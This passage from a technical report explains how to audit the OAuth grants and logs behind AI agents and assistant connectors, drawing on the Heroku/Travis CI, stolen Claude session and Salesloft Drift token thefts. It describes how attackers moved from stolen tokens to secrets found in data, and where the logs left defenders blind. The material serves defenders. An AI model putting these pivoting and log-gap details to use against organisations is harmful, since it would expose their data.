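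Giving the agent its own credential before an incident avoids this problem. Someone also has to save the Git events, because GitHub deletes the record of a push after a week, while the commit can stay in the repository for decades.

### The Heroku and Travis CI thefts of 2022

In April 2022 an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to download private code from dozens of organizations. GitHub had issued the tokens to apps run by Salesforce's hosting service Heroku and the automated code-testing service Travis CI. GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) listed five affected apps, four from Heroku and one from Travis CI. GitHub believed the attacker hadn't taken the tokens from GitHub's systems, because it does not store them in a usable form.

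On 12 April, GitHub's security team noticed someone using a stolen Amazon Web Services key to enter the systems of npm, GitHub's service for distributing JavaScript packages. This was the first sign of the theft, and it came from outside the OAuth records. The team concluded that the attacker had used one of the stolen tokens to download npm's private repositories and had found the key in them. By the evening of 13 April, the team had discovered the wider theft and revoked the tokens that GitHub and npm themselves had issued to the affected apps.

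A GitHub token had thus given access to Amazon's cloud, through a key that someone had left in the code. No list of scopes would have shown this. When working out what a coding agent can reach, an auditor should search its repositories for passwords and keys and include whatever those give access to.

GitHub then traced the tokens' use across its platform and found a consistent sequence. The attacker signed in to the API with the stolen tokens and, for most people who had authorized the affected apps, listed the organizations they belonged to. The attacker then picked targets, listed the private repositories of selected accounts and cloned some of those repositories. GitHub inferred from this pattern that the attacks were highly targeted.

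By 18 April, GitHub had notified the known victims whose repository contents the attacker had downloaded. On 22 April, it notified others whose repositories the attacker had listed but not downloaded. Such a list can still reveal the names of unannounced products.

The attacker could almost certainly have changed private code as well as read it, because an OAuth app needs the "repo" scope to read private code, and that scope also allows changes wherever the user has the right to make them. GitHub's account of the attack on its platform describes only listing and downloading, and GitHub initially concluded that the attacker had not modified any npm packages. Its follow-up, *npm security update* (2022), reported that by 2 June GitHub had notified every npm user for whom it could detect abuse. GitHub told the rest that it had no evidence that the attacker had accessed their data, which does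 not rule out access.

Customers depended heavily on these notifications. Heroku, quoted in The Stack's *GitHub hacked, npm data downloaded in an evolving supply chain attack*, said that the attacker had downloaded some of Heroku's private repositories on 9 April and that GitHub told Salesforce on 13 April. GitHub published its alert on 15 April. If GitHub kept Git events for seven days then, as it does now, the records of a download on 9 April would have been about to expire when the alert appeared, and a victim who waited for the notice of 18 April would have been too late to see them.

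#### What has changed since

Customers can now do more of the tracing themselves. In November 2022, GitHub let Enterprise Cloud customers search their audit logs by token (*Displaying authentication token data in your Enterprise audit log is generally available*, 2022). The 2023 test release extended token data to Git events, and GitHub made streaming of API requests generally available in January 2025. A company with all of these might now see one token being used to list its repositories and then clone several of them. It would still have to recognize the pattern, because it couldn't search for the token without calculating its hash, and normally only the supplier and the thief would have the token needed to do that.

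Revocation is faster too. Since March 2026, anyone who has an exposed OAuth app or GitHub App user token can submit it to GitHub for revocation without signing in (GitHub, 2026). GitHub emails the owner and records the revocation in their security log. The limit is 1,000 tokens per request and 60 requests an hour, so a supplier that discovers a theft could revoke up to 60,000 tokens in an hour. A victim that doesn't have the token value can't use this method.

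In August, GitHub began letting enterprise owners and organization administrators revoke all SSO authorizations of one credential type, for everyone or for one user (*Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*, 2026). If Ben's agent connects through an OAuth app, an administrator can deauthorize his OAuth app tokens without affecting his SSH keys. This includes automatic authorizations that the administrator cannot see individually. The tokens themselves can be deleted only for managed accounts. If Ben's account isn't managed, his tokens may still have access to his personal repositories and to organizations that don't enforce SSO.

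OAuth app tokens still last until someone revokes them or they go unused for a year, and they can't be limited to read-only access to private code. A similar theft from a supplier that uses a GitHub App would expose only the repositories in each installation, and the stolen access tokens would expire within eight hours. But a thief who also took the app's private key could create new installation tokens for every customer. GitHub's bulk revocation tools don't cover installation tokens, so each customer would have to suspend or uninstall the app.

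## Assistants with hosted connectors: access records split between two companies

General-purpose assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT reach work mail and files in outside services through connectors that the assistant's supplier runs. Suppose Ana stops using Inbox Helper and connects Claude to her company's Google Workspace and to Slack, a workplace chat service. Google and Slack have records of the grants and of some of the calls Claude makes. Anthropic has records of Ana's Claude account, her conversations and the connectors she added. Her company's administrator can look up most of the platforms' records directly but depends on Anthropic for the records it holds.

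### From Ana's browser to her mail

When Ana signs in to Claude, her browser stores a session cookie that keeps her signed in. Claude needs a token for an MCP server, and that server needs access to the platform that holds the data. The table shows who usually controls each connection, inferred from the roles in OAuth.

| Link | Credential | Who stores it | Who has a record of it | Who can end it |
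|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's session with Claude | Session cookie | Ana's browser | Ana, Anthropic | Ana, Anthropic |
| Claude's authorization to the MCP server | Access token, often a refresh token | Anthropic | Anthropic, the server's operator | Ana, Anthropic, the server's operator |
| The grant at the data platform | The platform's own tokens | The MCP server's operator | Ana, the platform, the company's administrator there | Ana, the administrator, the platform |

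If the platform runs the MCP server itself, as Slack does, one grant can cover both of the lower rows. Bold Security's *Account Confusion Risk in Claude Connectors Allows Corporate Data Exfiltration* traces how Claude connects to Slack. Ana gives her consent on Slack in her browser, but a proxy on Anthropic's servers collects the token, stores it with her Claude account and refreshes it. When Claude sends Slack a request, the proxy attaches the token and forwards the request. The browser never receives the token, so malware on Ana's laptop can copy her Claude cookie but not the Slack token.

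MCP servers that a user adds through Claude's desktop app are an exception. According to Bold Security, the desktop app is essentially the application that starts the authorization in this case, so the auditor may also need to check the laptop for tokens.

### What the MCP specification requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July release, makes authorization optional. Connectors that support authorization and communicate over HTTP, as hosted ones do, should follow the document's rules. Programs that run on the user's computer and exchange text directly with the assistant should instead take credentials from their environment, which may leave no OAuth record of their link to the assistant.

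To start a connection, Claude sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses the request and replies with the address of a document that names its authorization server. The reply should also list the scopes needed. Claude then sends Ana's browser to that authorization server for consent. Claude must include a "resource" parameter with the MCP server's address in both the authorization request and the later token request. This lets the authorization server bind the token to that MCP server, which must reject any token meant for another server.

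If an attacker steals a token that Claude uses with an MCP server for contracts, an MCP server for payroll should reject it, even if both servers accept Ana's sign-in. The contracts server will still accept the token, and the attacker's requests there will look legitimate. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also notes that restricting a token to one server works only if the authorization server supports it. The client must send the parameter that requests this restriction either way, so its presence in a request doesn't prove that the resulting token is restricted.

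An MCP server must not forward the token it receives from Claude to another service. If it needs data from Google, it has to get a separate token from Google's authorization server. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives auditing as one reason for this ban. If a server forwards someone else's token, the platform's log can show the wrong source for the request, and the forwarding server may be unable to tell its own clients apart.

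Using separate tokens doesn't solve the problem South described, because the platform may receive only the MCP server's client ID. If an MCP server serves both Claude and ChatGPT, its calls to Google could look the same whichever assistant made the request. Only the server's operator can then match the assistant's request to the call to Google, and only if it logs both.

Under the specification, if Claude has permission to read files and a task requires writing one, the MCP server should refuse the request and list the missing scope. Claude should then request a new token with that scope added to the ones it requested before. A connector that began with read access can therefore accumulate permissions as Ana uses it, and the latest list of scopes doesn't show which task needed which one. If the platform logs each authorization, as Google does, the auditor can at least date the additions.

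Grouping calls by task is difficult too. MCP has had no protocol-level sessions since the July release, so an auditor can't expect the twenty calls made to answer one question to share a session ID. The supplier has to provide the link between those calls and a conversation.

### One client ID for every Claude user

Slack receives the same client ID from every Claude user, organization and desktop installation, according to Bold Security. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls this a static client ID and describes it as normal for an MCP server that connects many clients to one outside service.

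The same product has different client IDs on different platforms. The Agentic AI Foundation says the July release reinforced this separation, since a client's credentials belong to the authorization server that issued them. An auditor who has Claude's client ID for Slack therefore needs a different ID to find Claude in Google's OAuth log.

In the search results, the user field identifies the employee but not the task. If Ana asks Claude about a delivery while a scheduled task summarizes her mail, both can produce calls with her name and the same client ID. Google plans to require dedicated client IDs for agents, which has drawn complaints from customers and developers, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*. The requirement wouldn't give each user or task a separate ID.

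Sometimes even the user field doesn't identify who made a request. Anthropic released Claude Tag, an assistant for Slack, on 23 June 2026. The security company Tenable says that Claude Tag uses the sender's own connectors in a direct message, but in a shared channel it answers any member using an "access bundle" attached to the channel. If the purchasing channel's bundle includes a GitHub repository, Ana and a new contractor could each ask Claude to read a file there, and GitHub's log might show the same credential both times. The Slack thread would show who made each request.

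Adding the contractor to the channel may give them access to the repository's contents through Claude, even if nobody changes a permission on GitHub. To work out reach, the auditor therefore needs the bundle's contents and the channel's membership on the relevant date.

A shared client ID also creates a security risk for MCP servers that forward users to another platform for consent. The platform may remember that Ana approved the server's client ID and skip the consent screen next time. An attacker who registers a program with the same server could exploit that earlier approval. The Model Context Protocol requires such servers to record which programs each user has approved and to ask users for approval before sending them to the platform. An auditor who finds only one consent event at the platform should therefore ask the server's operator how many programs relied on that consent.

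### Comparing the two sets of records

The data platform and the supplier can record different information about the same connection, as the table shows. Whether the supplier keeps its information and gives it to customers depends on the product and the customer's plan.

| Question | Data platform | Assistant's supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Whose mailbox or files can the assistant open? | Yes | Often, from the connected account |
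| Which scopes did the user approve? | Yes | Yes, from the token response |
| Which assistant account holds the connection? | No, if all accounts share a client ID | Yes |
| What did the user ask for? | No | Yes, in the conversation |
| Which tool did the model call? | Only the resulting API calls | Yes |
| Which items did the platform return? | Sometimes | Yes, if it keeps the results |
| From which device did the user ask? | No, because the supplier's server makes the call | Yes |

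The assistant's settings can show a narrower permission than the one the platform has on record. In August 2026, Anthropic began letting Claude send email through its Gmail connector. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail and Drive* that users can choose to review an email before Claude sends it. Like any limit set in the product, that choice doesn't restrict someone who steals the Google token.

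Statements about what a connector can reach also need checking against the user's rights. ad-cloud-sec's *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector* quotes a promise in Anthropic's security guide that users of the Microsoft 365 connector cannot open other users' private files or emails. The article argues that this doesn't hold for employees with administrative roles, because the connector uses delegated permissions. The objection is fair where such a role gives access to colleagues' data, because the role then extends the assistant's reach too. But it doesn't apply equally to every permission. Delegated Mail.Read, for example, covers the user's own mailbox.

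An administrator's list of approved connectors is a policy, like Google's list of trusted applications. It shows that employees may connect Claude to Slack, but not who has done so. To find out what happened, the company needs the supplier's audit export, a file or feed of events from its assistant accounts. The most useful export would include, for each tool call, the user, the connector, the time, the conversation and an identifier for the item returned. An export limited to sign-ins and settings changes might show that Ana added a mail connector in March, but not that Claude read 300 messages in April.

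The marked-file test suggested for Google's logs also works on the supplier's export. It is worth running separately for Claude and ChatGPT, because Bold Security's account of the token store and the shared client ID concerns Claude, and OpenAI may have divided the work differently.

Even a complete export normally covers only the company's own assistant accounts, so it will miss a personal account that an employee has connected to company data.

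### A work connector on a private account

Bold Security found that an employee can add a company-approved connector to their personal Claude account. For example, Ana's company might approve the Slack connector for its own Claude accounts. If Ana adds the connector to her personal Claude account instead and approves access to her work Slack account, her personal Claude account can read the company's messages.

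Slack's consent screen looks the same in both cases. It identifies Claude and lists the scopes, but Slack has no information about which Claude account started the request. Anthropic's server links the grant to that account afterwards. Bold Security thinks a mistake is especially likely when someone has work and private browser profiles open side by side. It is less likely with Claude's desktop app, which requires the same Claude account in the browser and the app, although a user could still make the same connection deliberately.

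Claude can still open only what Ana's Slack account and the approved scopes allow, but the data now enters an account that the company doesn't control. Bold Security points out that the company's agreement on model training may not cover that account, that Ana can read the stored conversations after she leaves her job, and that Claude could pass the messages to other services she has connected privately. Disabling her Slack account should stop new reads, but it won't delete conversations that already contain company messages.

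Bold Security claims that the organization has no way to see such a connection. That goes too far, because the grant itself is at the platform, and the administrator may be able to compare it with the company's assistant accounts. Let $P$ be the employees whose platform accounts have a grant for the assistant, and $S$ the employees whose company assistant accounts have the matching connector. The difference

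$$P \setminus S$$

contains the people to ask about first. If Google lists 60 employees with a grant for Claude and the company's Claude records match 52 of them, the other eight may have connected a private Claude account. Some may simply have grants left over from a connector they no longer use.

The comparison misses anyone who connected both accounts, because that person belongs to both sets. It also requires the supplier to show administrators which employees have added which connectors. If the supplier doesn't, the company can ask the employees or inspect their devices. Bold Security, which sells device-monitoring software, concludes that only the device can reveal the mismatch. Anthropic's records could also reveal it, since Anthropic stores the link between the token and the account, but Anthropic would have to disclose information about a private customer to that customer's employer.

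Anthropic could reduce accidental connections by showing the active Claude account before it sends the user to Slack. The employer's administrator can't add that notice, so for now they have to explain the danger to employees.

### Stolen Claude sessions

In late August 2026 Anthropic emailed users whose Claude sessions had been stolen by malware on their computers. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* that the company signed these users out, removed their saved payment methods and refunded unauthorized charges. The malware collected passwords, browser cookies and other credentials and did not target Claude alone. Anthropic said it had no reason to think the infections came from Claude.

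A copied session cookie lets a thief use the account as someone who has already signed in, so two-factor authentication doesn't stop them. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts*, the thieves were using up victims' Claude allowances. Zorz doesn't report that they read connected mail or files. A thief with Ana's session cookie could do so, however, because Anthropic's proxy uses the Google token stored for her Claude account whenever a request comes from a valid session.

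If a thief used Ana's session this way, Google's log would probably show ordinary calls under Claude's client ID and Ana's name. The calls would come from Anthropic's servers, so the thief's location would not appear. Requiring approval before Claude sends mail might not help either, since the approval request would go to the thief.

Ana can check her own account for signs of the theft. Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions* explains that Claude shows each session's device and browser, approximate location and last update time. A policy change can also update that time, so a recent time doesn't prove that someone used the session. A copied cookie may also appear as Ana's existing session instead of a new one. An unfamiliar conversation would be better evidence, if the thief left it there.

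#### How many tokens Okta found

Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* gives a rough idea of how often such malware collects AI sessions. Okta, which sells identity and sign-in services, examined data stolen from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. A criminal vendor had released the data for free on Telegram on 2 August 2026.

| Provider | Unique sign-in tokens | Not expired on 2 August | Machines |
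|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all services | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft, all services | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |

Anthropic tokens were on 404 machines, about 7% of the total, and 29% of the tokens had not expired. Okta doesn't report trying to use them, and some may have stopped working because the user signed out or the provider intervened. The figures therefore give an upper limit on how many of these tokens still worked, not a count of hijacked accounts.

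OpenAI is not in the table because Okta counted its tokens in another format. Okta found 2,937 encrypted web tokens related to authentication, most of them from OpenAI, but does not report separately how many OpenAI tokens had expired. Comparing that total with Anthropic's 561 would not show which assistant's users are at greater risk.

The dataset can't support an estimate for all Claude users either. It contains only infected computers, and the vendor chose which data to give away as advertising. Okta concludes that most of the machines had AI-related session tokens, but this seems to depend on counting Google's general sign-in tokens, which also open mail and other services. Even if no machine appears twice, the other providers in Okta's list account for 2,748 machines, or 47%. This count leaves out OpenAI, for which Okta gives no machine count.

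The Google figure is more worrying for an administrator. Malware that copied Ana's Claude session may also have copied her Google session from the same browser, and the thief could then open her mailbox without using Claude. An investigator who searches only for Claude's client ID would miss that access.

### What a Workspace administrator can revoke

A Workspace administrator can see Ana's grant in Google's token list, under the assistant's client ID, and can delete it or block the application for everyone. Press coverage has claimed that administrators can't see or revoke the Google grants behind stolen assistant sessions, but this is wrong for a company's own Google accounts. The claim is closer to the truth for the Claude session, which Google doesn't issue and can't end.

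The effects of the usual emergency steps differ accordingly.

| Step | Thief's Claude session | Claude's grant at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or Ana signs out all sessions | Ends | Probably remains |
| An administrator deletes the grant at Google | Continues | Ends |
| Ana changes her Google password | Probably continues | Google revokes the tokens if they include mail scopes |
| Ana removes the connector in Claude | Continues | Depends on whether Anthropic also revokes it at Google |

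Deleting the grant stops new reads from Google, but the thief can still open old conversations that contain text from Ana's mail. Ending the Claude session shuts the thief out of those conversations, but the connector may work again as soon as Ana signs back in, because Anthropic stores its token separately from her cookie. To stop both kinds of access, an administrator has to deal with both companies.

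"Log out of all sessions" may also leave tokens for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in place. Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions* says the option signs the user out of web browsers, phones and desktop applications, and describes a separate settings page for removing Claude Code's tokens. A developer such as Ben should check both.

Anthropic told users to remove the malware before changing passwords, because the thief could steal the new ones from a computer that was still infected. Similarly, an administrator who deletes Ana's grant should also end her Google sessions. Otherwise a thief who has both cookies might be able to reconnect Claude to her account, and the log would record that as Ana's own consent.

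The Workspace administrator can't see some grants. If Ana connects Claude to a private Gmail account that contains forwarded work mail, the grant is outside the company's Workspace, and only she, Google and the supplier can end it.

### Finding connections from the browser

Some companies look for such connections in employees' browsers, where most consents take place. Okta offers a plugin, the Secure Access Monitor (SAM), that companies install in browsers they manage. According to Okta's *Discover shadow AI agents using the SAM plugin*, the plugin captures the application, the service it connects to, the scopes and the browser user's account. Okta's software then labels grants that may belong to AI agents.

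This can reveal a connection to a service where the company has no administrator, such as a free project-planning tool that an employee uses for work. It can also date grants on platforms that don't store a date. It works only in managed browsers, so it misses a consent on Ana's private phone. An administrator's approval for the whole company will look different from 2,000 individual consents, and an agent with service access may never open a browser. The first data can take up to two days to appear in Okta's console, which then updates daily.

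Okta's documentation is inconsistent about whose name appears beside a grant. *AI agent discovery* calls that person "the granting user", but *Assess AI agents that have privileged OAuth scopes* warns that the browser user, the person signed in to the managed browser, may not be the one who granted the token.

Suppose Ben has signed in to the managed browser on a shared warehouse computer, and Ana uses that browser to connect an assistant to her own Google account. Okta could list Ben as the browser user, while Google's log shows that Ana authorized the application. An administrator who relied only on Okta's entry would question the wrong person and might look for the grant in the wrong account. Google's log is better evidence of whose data the assistant can reach, and Okta's entry helps establish where the consent took place.

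The plugin may not solve the problem of private Claude accounts either. The fields Okta describes identify the browser user and the two applications, but not the assistant account that receives the connection. Ana could be signed in to her work browser profile and a private Claude account at the same time. To detect that, the software on her device would have to record which Claude account was active when she gave consent.

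Okta's instructions for handling a risky grant depend on who controls the service. For applications the company manages, the administrator reduces or revokes the scopes in the application's console. For unmanaged applications, Okta advises asking the person who made the grant to do this, so the administrator needs to distinguish the granting user from the browser user.

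## Salesloft Drift, 2025: stolen tokens from an AI chat product

In August 2025 an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, which hold records of customers, sales and support requests. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Drift's supplier, Salesloft, kept its customers' tokens on its own servers, much as Anthropic does for Claude's connectors, so one break-in gave access to many companies' data.

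Drift's AI model played no part in the theft. The attacker sent requests straight to Salesforce with a Python program.

### How the attacker got the tokens

According to notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker downloaded several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, later reported that the attacker had used Salesloft's personal access tokens to look for secrets and had taken some. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took Drift customers' OAuth tokens.

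SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) attributes the attacker's move from GitHub to AWS to deployment secrets that Salesloft kept in GitHub. The attacker went from code to AWS to OAuth tokens, whereas in the Heroku and Travis CI thefts, stolen OAuth tokens led to private code and then to an AWS key. In September CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker first got into the GitHub account, and Mandiant's closing summary doesn't explain it either.

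Drift's customers could not have detected the theft from their own logs until the attacker used a token. By then the attacker had been in Salesloft's systems for more than four months.

### Access, revocation and the mailboxes

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's threat intelligence group, says the attacker accessed Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August. The attacker queried customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and exported large amounts of data. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Google said the attacks stopped then, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*.

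Salesloft at first wrongly told customers that the incident affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to access mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, which had apparently stayed valid for eight days after the Salesforce tokens stopped working. It also advised Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

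Google says the attacker could reach only the mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift. Drift Email therefore seems to have held ordinary user grants, which tokens.list would have shown. With domain-wide delegation, the same theft could have exposed every mailbox in a customer's Workspace.

Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which they created in the other service and pasted into Drift. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally by changing Drift's client keys, but it had to ask customers to revoke their API keys themselves. A list of OAuth grants doesn't include API keys, but the integrations page in Drift's settings did list those connections.

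Salesforce disabled its connection to Drift on 27 August and to all other Salesloft products the next day, according to its *Security Advisories*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Salesforce restored the other connections in September but kept Drift disabled.

### More than 700 potentially affected organizations

The figure of 700 comes from Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence group, who told CyberScoop in August that the group knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Salesforce referred at the same time to a "small number of customers", but neither is a count of companies that lost data.

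CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* includes Okta among more than 700 Drift customers that were targeted, although the attacker failed to get into Okta's Salesforce account. By the time it was published, nearly 40 companies had said publicly that the attacks involved them, and more than 20 of those were security vendors. Security vendors have unusual reasons to disclose, so other victims probably stayed silent. The number of companies that lost data is likely between 40 and 700.

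### What the grant could have told an administrator

Salesforce calls its record of an outside application a connected app. According to Salesforce's *Connected Apps*, this record identifies the sign-in protocol the application uses, and Salesforce can attach policies to it, such as when the application's access expires. The application gets its access through a user. For example, to reconnect Drift, Salesloft instructed administrators to press "Connect Account", log in with their Salesforce credentials and authorize the connection.

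Drift therefore had user-delegated access, so it could read nearly everything if a Salesforce administrator had connected it, and much less if a sales manager had. Google's report mentions a "Drift connection user" and Cloudflare (2025) mentions disabling "the Drift user account", so some companies had probably given the integration its own account. A separate account is better because an administrator can reduce its rights without affecting an employee, and nobody will mistake its log entries for a person's work.

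An auditor would learn little more from Drift's scopes about what it could reach. Salesforce's usual scope for integrations, "api", lets an application use Salesforce's programming interfaces with the user's rights, and it does not separate support cases from sales contacts. Google's report doesn't list Drift's scopes, but Drift exchanged customer records with Salesforce, so it very probably held "api" or a broader scope.

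An administrator could have found Drift on Salesforce's Connected Apps OAuth Usage page. Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) says the page lists the applications in use, how many users each one has, and whether the company has installed them. If one account had connected Drift for the whole company, the page would have shown one user, even if that user could open every support case the company had ever received. To learn what Drift might reach, the administrator had to identify the user and look up that user's rights.

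Old connections are harder to find because the usage page may leave out applications that nobody has used recently, according to Alibaba Cloud's *阿里云上的Salesforce 针对 Connected Apps 使用限制的变更及准备工作*, a help page for the version of Salesforce on Alibaba's cloud. The security company Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons, but its token still worked in August because Zscaler did not plan to retire it until the end of that month. SpyCloud was no longer a Salesloft customer, but the attacker still got in. Trend Micro infers that nobody had deactivated SpyCloud's token when the contract ended.

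### Passwords and keys in support cases

People who ask for technical help often paste in logs, passwords or keys, so anyone who can read a company's support cases may be able to get into systems outside Salesforce. Larsen and colleagues think such access was the attacker's main goal. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service.

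For someone holding a stolen token, let $R_0$ be the reach of the grant, $K(R)$ the working credentials that appear in data readable within $R$, and $R_k$ what credential $k$ opens. The possible reach then grows in steps:

$$R_{n+1} = R_n \cup \bigcup_{k \in K(R_n)} R_k$$

It stops growing when a step turns up no new credentials. To find $K(R_0)$, an auditor has to search the data itself.

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services, searched its exposed support cases and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced all of them and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. Customers had included the tokens in support requests, so the theft put at risk companies that may never have used Drift. JFrog's *Salesforce data incident identified, linked to Third-Party Salesloft Drift* (2025) also reports that a small number of JFrog customers had support cases containing secrets.

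There is some evidence that the attacker tried the credentials they found. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they checked whether a Cloudflare API token worked, and it didn't. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, but suggests it may have come from another Drift customer's data. In late August, Mandiant had seen no further use of stolen credentials in its current investigations, but it was early to judge because a thief can hold credentials for months before using them.

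A company can do this search before an incident. Google recommends searching Salesforce for "AKIA", which marks a long-term AWS key, and for words such as "password" and "secret", or running a program that scans for secrets. If Ana's company found 30 live keys in its support cases, replacing them would reduce the reach of every application that can read those cases, without changing any grant.

### Which records were left

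The attacker tried to remove traces of the attack, but according to Larsen and colleagues, this did not affect the logs. Whether a company could read the relevant logs depended more on what it had paid for and how quickly it looked. The table combines details from Salesforce's *An Architect's Guide to Event Monitoring* and *Access and Use Your Event Log Files*.

| Record | What it can show | Paid product needed | How long it lasts |
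|---|---|---|---|
| Login History | Attempts to sign in | No | 6 months |
| Setup Audit Trail | Administrators' changes to settings | No | 6 months |
| Basic event log files | Sign-ins with network addresses, sign-outs, total API calls | No, on Enterprise, Unlimited and Performance editions | 1 day |
| Full event log files | Many more events, including queries | Yes | Up to 1 year |
| Event log objects | Many of the same events in searchable form | Yes | 30 days |
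| Stored real-time events | Selected events, if an administrator turned on storage | Yes | Usually 6 months |

Cloudflare and the business-software company Workday both learned of the problem on 23 August, five days after the last access in Google's report. The basic event log files from the theft had expired by then. A company without the paid product could still use Login History to prove that somebody had signed in as Drift, and when, but its own records did not include that person's queries. Google advised affected companies to request the queries through a Salesforce support case, so Salesforce evidently held records that some of its customers could not see.

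Salesforce warns that even its paid event log files can have gaps, for instance when it migrates a customer's account, and that companies shouldn't treat them as a system of record.

#### Addresses, client names and queries

Google published 20 network addresses linked to the attack, 18 of them exit points of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. At Cloudflare, the attacker used only the other two, which belonged to the hosting services AWS and DigitalOcean, so an investigator there who looked only for Tor connections would have missed the attacker.

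Salesloft offered a better test by publishing the IP addresses Drift connects from. It told companies to treat as suspect any successful connection made with a Drift token from another address. This works even if nobody has identified the attacker's addresses, but it would fail against an attacker who sent the requests from inside Drift's cloud.

The client name that software sends with each request is weaker evidence. "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0" was distinctive enough to search for, but Google's list also includes "python-requests/2.32.4", the default name of a common programming library that legitimate integrations use too. An unfamiliar name is much stronger evidence when it comes from an unfamiliar address on an account that only Drift uses.

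Query logs came closest to showing what the attacker took. Google recommended checking UniqueQuery events, which log queries written in Salesforce's query language. Each query specifies a type of record and the fields to return, so an affected company can rerun it to see roughly what the attacker received, though the results may differ if people have since edited or deleted records.

### How three companies worked out what was exposed

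Cloudflare published a timeline with times to the second. The attacker signed in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and listed its record types. The next day they ran a broad query on support cases, and on 14 August they counted accounts, contacts and users. On 17 August they exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes. The timeline includes individual queries, so Cloudflare must have had the paid logs or received the records from someone who did.

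Cloudflare concluded from the requests that the attacker had taken only the text of cases and the contact details in them, not attachments. It checked this against sign-in records, network logs and data from its own computers. It then found the 104 tokens by searching the text with purpose-built tools for known token formats and unusually random strings.

The dates also show how much customers depended on suppliers to notify them. More than four days passed between the first sign-in and the main export, and an alert about an unfamiliar address during that time could have prevented most of the loss. Salesloft revoked the tokens and published a notice on 20 August, but Cloudflare had no indication then that its own data was involved. Salesforce and Salesloft notified it three days later.

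Workday hired a forensic firm, which confirmed that the attacker had not opened contracts, order forms or case attachments stored in Salesforce. Workday found that the attacker's searches had returned only a very small part of its data, including contact details and basic case information. It still searched all its cases for credentials, which was sensible because the harm to a customer from one missed working key could far outweigh the effort of searching a few thousand extra cases.

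The software company Elastic had received no notification but investigated because it used Drift. It found that its Salesforce account was untouched, but Drift Email might have given the attacker read-only access to one inbox. Elastic did not say which messages, if any, the attacker had read. It scanned the inbox, found a small number of messages with potentially valid credentials, and warned the affected customers. When a log can't identify individual messages, an investigator has little choice but to assume that the attacker read the whole mailbox.

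### What a scope review would have caught

Customers had approved Drift and deliberately given it an OAuth grant. Sam Curry, Zscaler's chief information security officer, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire. A reviewer who compared Drift's scopes with its stated purpose would probably have approved them.

A careful review could have caught connections that were no longer needed, like those at Zscaler and SpyCloud, and excessive rights on the connection user. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, and it isn't obvious that a chat agent needs to read the text of every support case for that. If Drift's account had been unable to open cases, the stolen token could not have exposed the 104 API tokens. The reviewer would have found this problem in the user's rights, because the scopes don't specify access to cases.

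Okta was also a Drift customer, and its case shows that the grant had little effect on the outcome. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because the connection came from an address that Okta had not allowed. A list of scopes might have looked the same for Okta and Cloudflare. Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that setting up such restrictions is a manual process that needs help from every supplier involved, and Okta says many cloud services don't offer them.

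The review should also cover where the supplier stores its tokens, although no grant records this. SpecterOps points out that customers saw Drift as an approved application within Salesforce, but that their data was only as safe as Salesloft's AWS environment.

### What Salesforce has changed

In September 2025 Salesforce began blocking most users from connected apps that their company has not installed. According to Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce Hardens Connected Apps Security Amid Social Engineering Attacks*, Salesforce announced the change on 18 August, before Salesloft's first notice about Drift, during a campaign in which attackers tricked employees. The change would not have stopped the Drift theft, because installed apps kept working, as did most existing authorizations of uninstalled ones. It still helps auditors, because new apps must go through an administrator. Salesforce also recommends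 a setting that lets administrators choose who may use each installed app.

In November 2025 attackers compromised another supplier, Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that the controls that protected Okta in August worked again.

Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* describes four requirements the company has since set for partners whose applications run in more than two customers' live accounts. The last column describes what each would do against tokens stolen from a supplier's servers.

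| Requirement | What it does | Effect on a theft like Drift's |
|---|---|---|
| Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) | Protects the authorization code during connection | None, because the supplier already has its tokens |
| Refresh token rotation | Replaces the refresh token at each use and cancels the old one | Limits how long a copy works, unless the thief can keep copying new ones |
| 30-day idle limit | Cancels refresh tokens that nobody uses for 30 days | Ends forgotten connections, unless the supplier's software keeps refreshing them |
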